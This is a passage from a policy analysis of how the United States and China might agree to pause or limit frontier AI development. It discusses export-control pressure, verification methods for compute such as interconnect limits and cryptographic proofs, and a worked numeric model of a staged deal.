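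Safety research would usually be less useful to a state that cheats. Carnegie Endowment (2026) gives the example of a technique that makes a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, which the United States should want even its adversaries to adopt. Those percentages are hard to predict. For example, training from human feedback, which safety researchers helped to develop, also made chatbots good enough to sell. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines which areas of research might be safe for rivals to share.

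Gan considers a stronger version, in which the follower must do as much safety research as the leader for as long as both comply. This makes the pause safer without speeding up a secret project. In the example, it extends how long the agreement is worth keeping from 18.9 to 25.5 months. Inspectors would have to check the safety work too, but the extension would remain as long as this added no more than 27 per cent to the cost of monitoring.

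Governments could also share what finished AI systems produce. MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), would halt dangerous advances while preserving access to safe current applications. A country given such access over the internet could lose it for cheating, but could also train its own models on the systems' answers, as American agencies accuse Chinese laboratories of doing. Sharing new medicines or the income from AI services would give away less of the technology.

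*Verification for International AI Governance* is most optimistic about pooled resources, such as a jointly run research centre, because members can see how the shared institution uses them. It cites the European Coal and Steel Community, which France, West Germany and four other countries formed in 1951, only six years after the Second World War. But those countries were becoming allies, unlike the United States and China.

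### Pressure instead of payment

In October 2026, Salib and his co-author, Simon Goldstein, proposed threatening China with throttling to get it to accept a mutual slowdown. The threat raises G in the formula by making China worse off without the agreement. If a pause would leave China worse off by 4, but refusing it would bring new restrictions that leave China worse off by 10, the pause becomes worth 6 to China.

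Restrictions on chips would be the most obvious threat. Rhodium estimates that strict enforcement would double the American advantage in computing power in 2027, from six times China's capacity to twelve times. By 2030 the advantage could be 17 times if Chinese chip production grew slowly, but only five times if it grew quickly. Washington therefore has more leverage now than it may have in a few years. American companies would bear part of the cost through lost sales.

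China can also retaliate, as it did when it restricted exports of critical minerals in response to American chip controls (Liu and Lee, *Strategic Stalemates*, 2026). Controls also tend to weaken with time, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc. The study cites Huawei, which recovered from American restrictions by developing its own technology.

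The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* agrees that export controls are the biggest constraint on Chinese AI, but doubts that Beijing would negotiate a real limit at all. Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and some think Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. The article also says China has a poor record of keeping its arms control commitments.

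If signing ends the restrictions, the threat could also lead a rival to sign while planning to cheat, so successful pressure may raise c as well as G. Goldstein and Salib are right that China needs a reason to accept a pause, but a threat works only if compliance brings relief. After the Iran deal, a vague American promise to relax controls later would not persuade many people in Beijing. A published list of the controls Washington would lift at each step would be more convincing, especially if Congress had approved it.

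### Checking more while revealing less

States would need less compensation for inspections that reveal fewer secrets. On 24 November 2026, five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Shih and colleagues published a paper on this problem for the Safe AI Forum, which brings together Chinese and Western researchers. They turn broad aims into concrete, checkable claims, then discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, which they consider complementary but not equally mature. Neither government has endorsed the paper, but it gives negotiators terms that researchers from both countries already accept.

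The methods in earlier surveys fit these labels fairly well. Oversight would include inspectors who count chips, interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers. Proof would include repeating part of a data centre's work to check its records. Infrastructure would include devices that limit or record what the chips do.

| Method | What it can show | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and cameras | Declared chips have not left the site | Usable now, with access |
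| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Many kinds of violation, including hidden sites | Usable soon, but nobody knows how well they would work |
| Limits on connections between chips | The chips cannot easily train a large model together | Needs minor changes to existing equipment |
| Repeating samples of the work | The site's records are true | Needs a data centre that both sides trust, and better defences against faked records |
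| Devices that read traffic between chips | The chips did only what the operator declared | One version might take under two years to develop |
| Security features inside chips | What each chip did | Simple versions are common, but a state could probably defeat them |

Limits on connections are especially promising because inspectors don't need access to code, data or weights. Chips that train a model together must keep sending each other large updates, whereas a finished model mostly sends out text. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. For a model with 100 billion parameters, one full update is about 200 gigabytes. A connection limited to one megabyte a second could carry roughly 250,000 tokens of text each second, but would need more than two days to send that update. A group of 128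 H100s working alone would need about 62 years to reach 10^26 operations. But researchers keep finding ways to train with smaller updates, so the two sides would have to review the limit regularly.

Cryptographic proofs could protect even more, because they keep weights and data private. Dong also favours them in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on the website of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Proving what happened across a data centre with 100,000 chips is a much bigger task. *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that governments could do it within a few years if they installed special-purpose hardware and built a data centre that both sides had checked. Its assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, including that small sites can train large models together with little loss of efficiency.

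*Verifying International Agreements on AI* is more cautious about the hardware and expects determined states to defeat it until engineers have made substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about an early agreement because physical access can often replace missing technology. But a state that fears inspection is the least likely to grant access, so it has the most to gain from paying for hardware research now.

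Combining imperfect methods can greatly improve detection. If the basic checks catch 70 per cent of violations and another method catches half of the rest, the detection probability rises to 85 per cent. A further method that catches half of what remains raises it to 92.5 per cent, more than State A requires. This works only if the methods fail for different reasons. Repeated samples and limits on connections would both miss an undeclared site, so at least one method should be good at finding hidden sites, as whistleblower programmes might be.

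### A package for two suspicious states

Suppose State A, which fears cheating, negotiates with State B, which fears inspection. B's figures also come from the earlier example: G is 10, L is 40 and c is 0.2. Both sides would have the same detection probability. With basic checks (declarations, satellites and chip counts), B would lose 2 through exposed secrets. Full access for inspectors would raise the detection probability to 0.95, but B would lose 20. A cares much less about being inspected, so the table leaves out A's losses from inspection.

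| Arrangement | Detection probability | Net value to A | Net value to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full limit, basic checks | 0.7 | −10 | 3.6 |
| Full limit, full access | 0.95 | 2.5 | −12.4 |
| First stage: six-month pause, basic checks | 0.7 | 0.25 | 1.4 |
| Second stage: full limit, protected checks | 0.925 | 3.1 | −1.6 |
| Second stage, with rented computing power | 0.925 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

No payment between the two states could make either of the first two arrangements acceptable to both, because the loser would lose more than the winner gained. The negotiators therefore begin with a six-month pause, which offers A a gain of 5 against a loss of 15, and B a gain of 5 against a loss of 10. Both states can sign, although the terms are only just acceptable to A.

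While the pause lasts, engineers from both countries test limits on connections at one site in each country, and both governments set up whistleblower programmes. If nobody finds a violation, A lowers its estimate of the chance that B cheats from 0.5 to 0.39, assuming that half of all cheaters would already have cheated. The second stage adds the new checks, which raise the detection probability to 0.925 but expose B's secrets, a loss of 9 to B. B would still refuse this stage, so A offers it rented computing power that is worth 3 to B and costs A 1.5.

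B receives the computing power month by month and loses it if it refuses an inspection. If A withdraws without evidence of cheating, B receives a deposit that A left with a third country. Both sides review the agreement every six months, and either can return to basic checks and a short pause.

The form of the payment matters a lot. If A sold B the chips instead, and this doubled A's loss from a missed violation to 200, the second stage would leave A about 1.4 worse off than no agreement. What A learns from the first stage matters less. If A decided that every cheater would have waited, its estimate of cheating would stay at 0.5, and making the full payment would leave it worse off than no agreement. A could still offer computing power that is worth 2 to B and lose only 1 itself, and both would come out slightly ahead.
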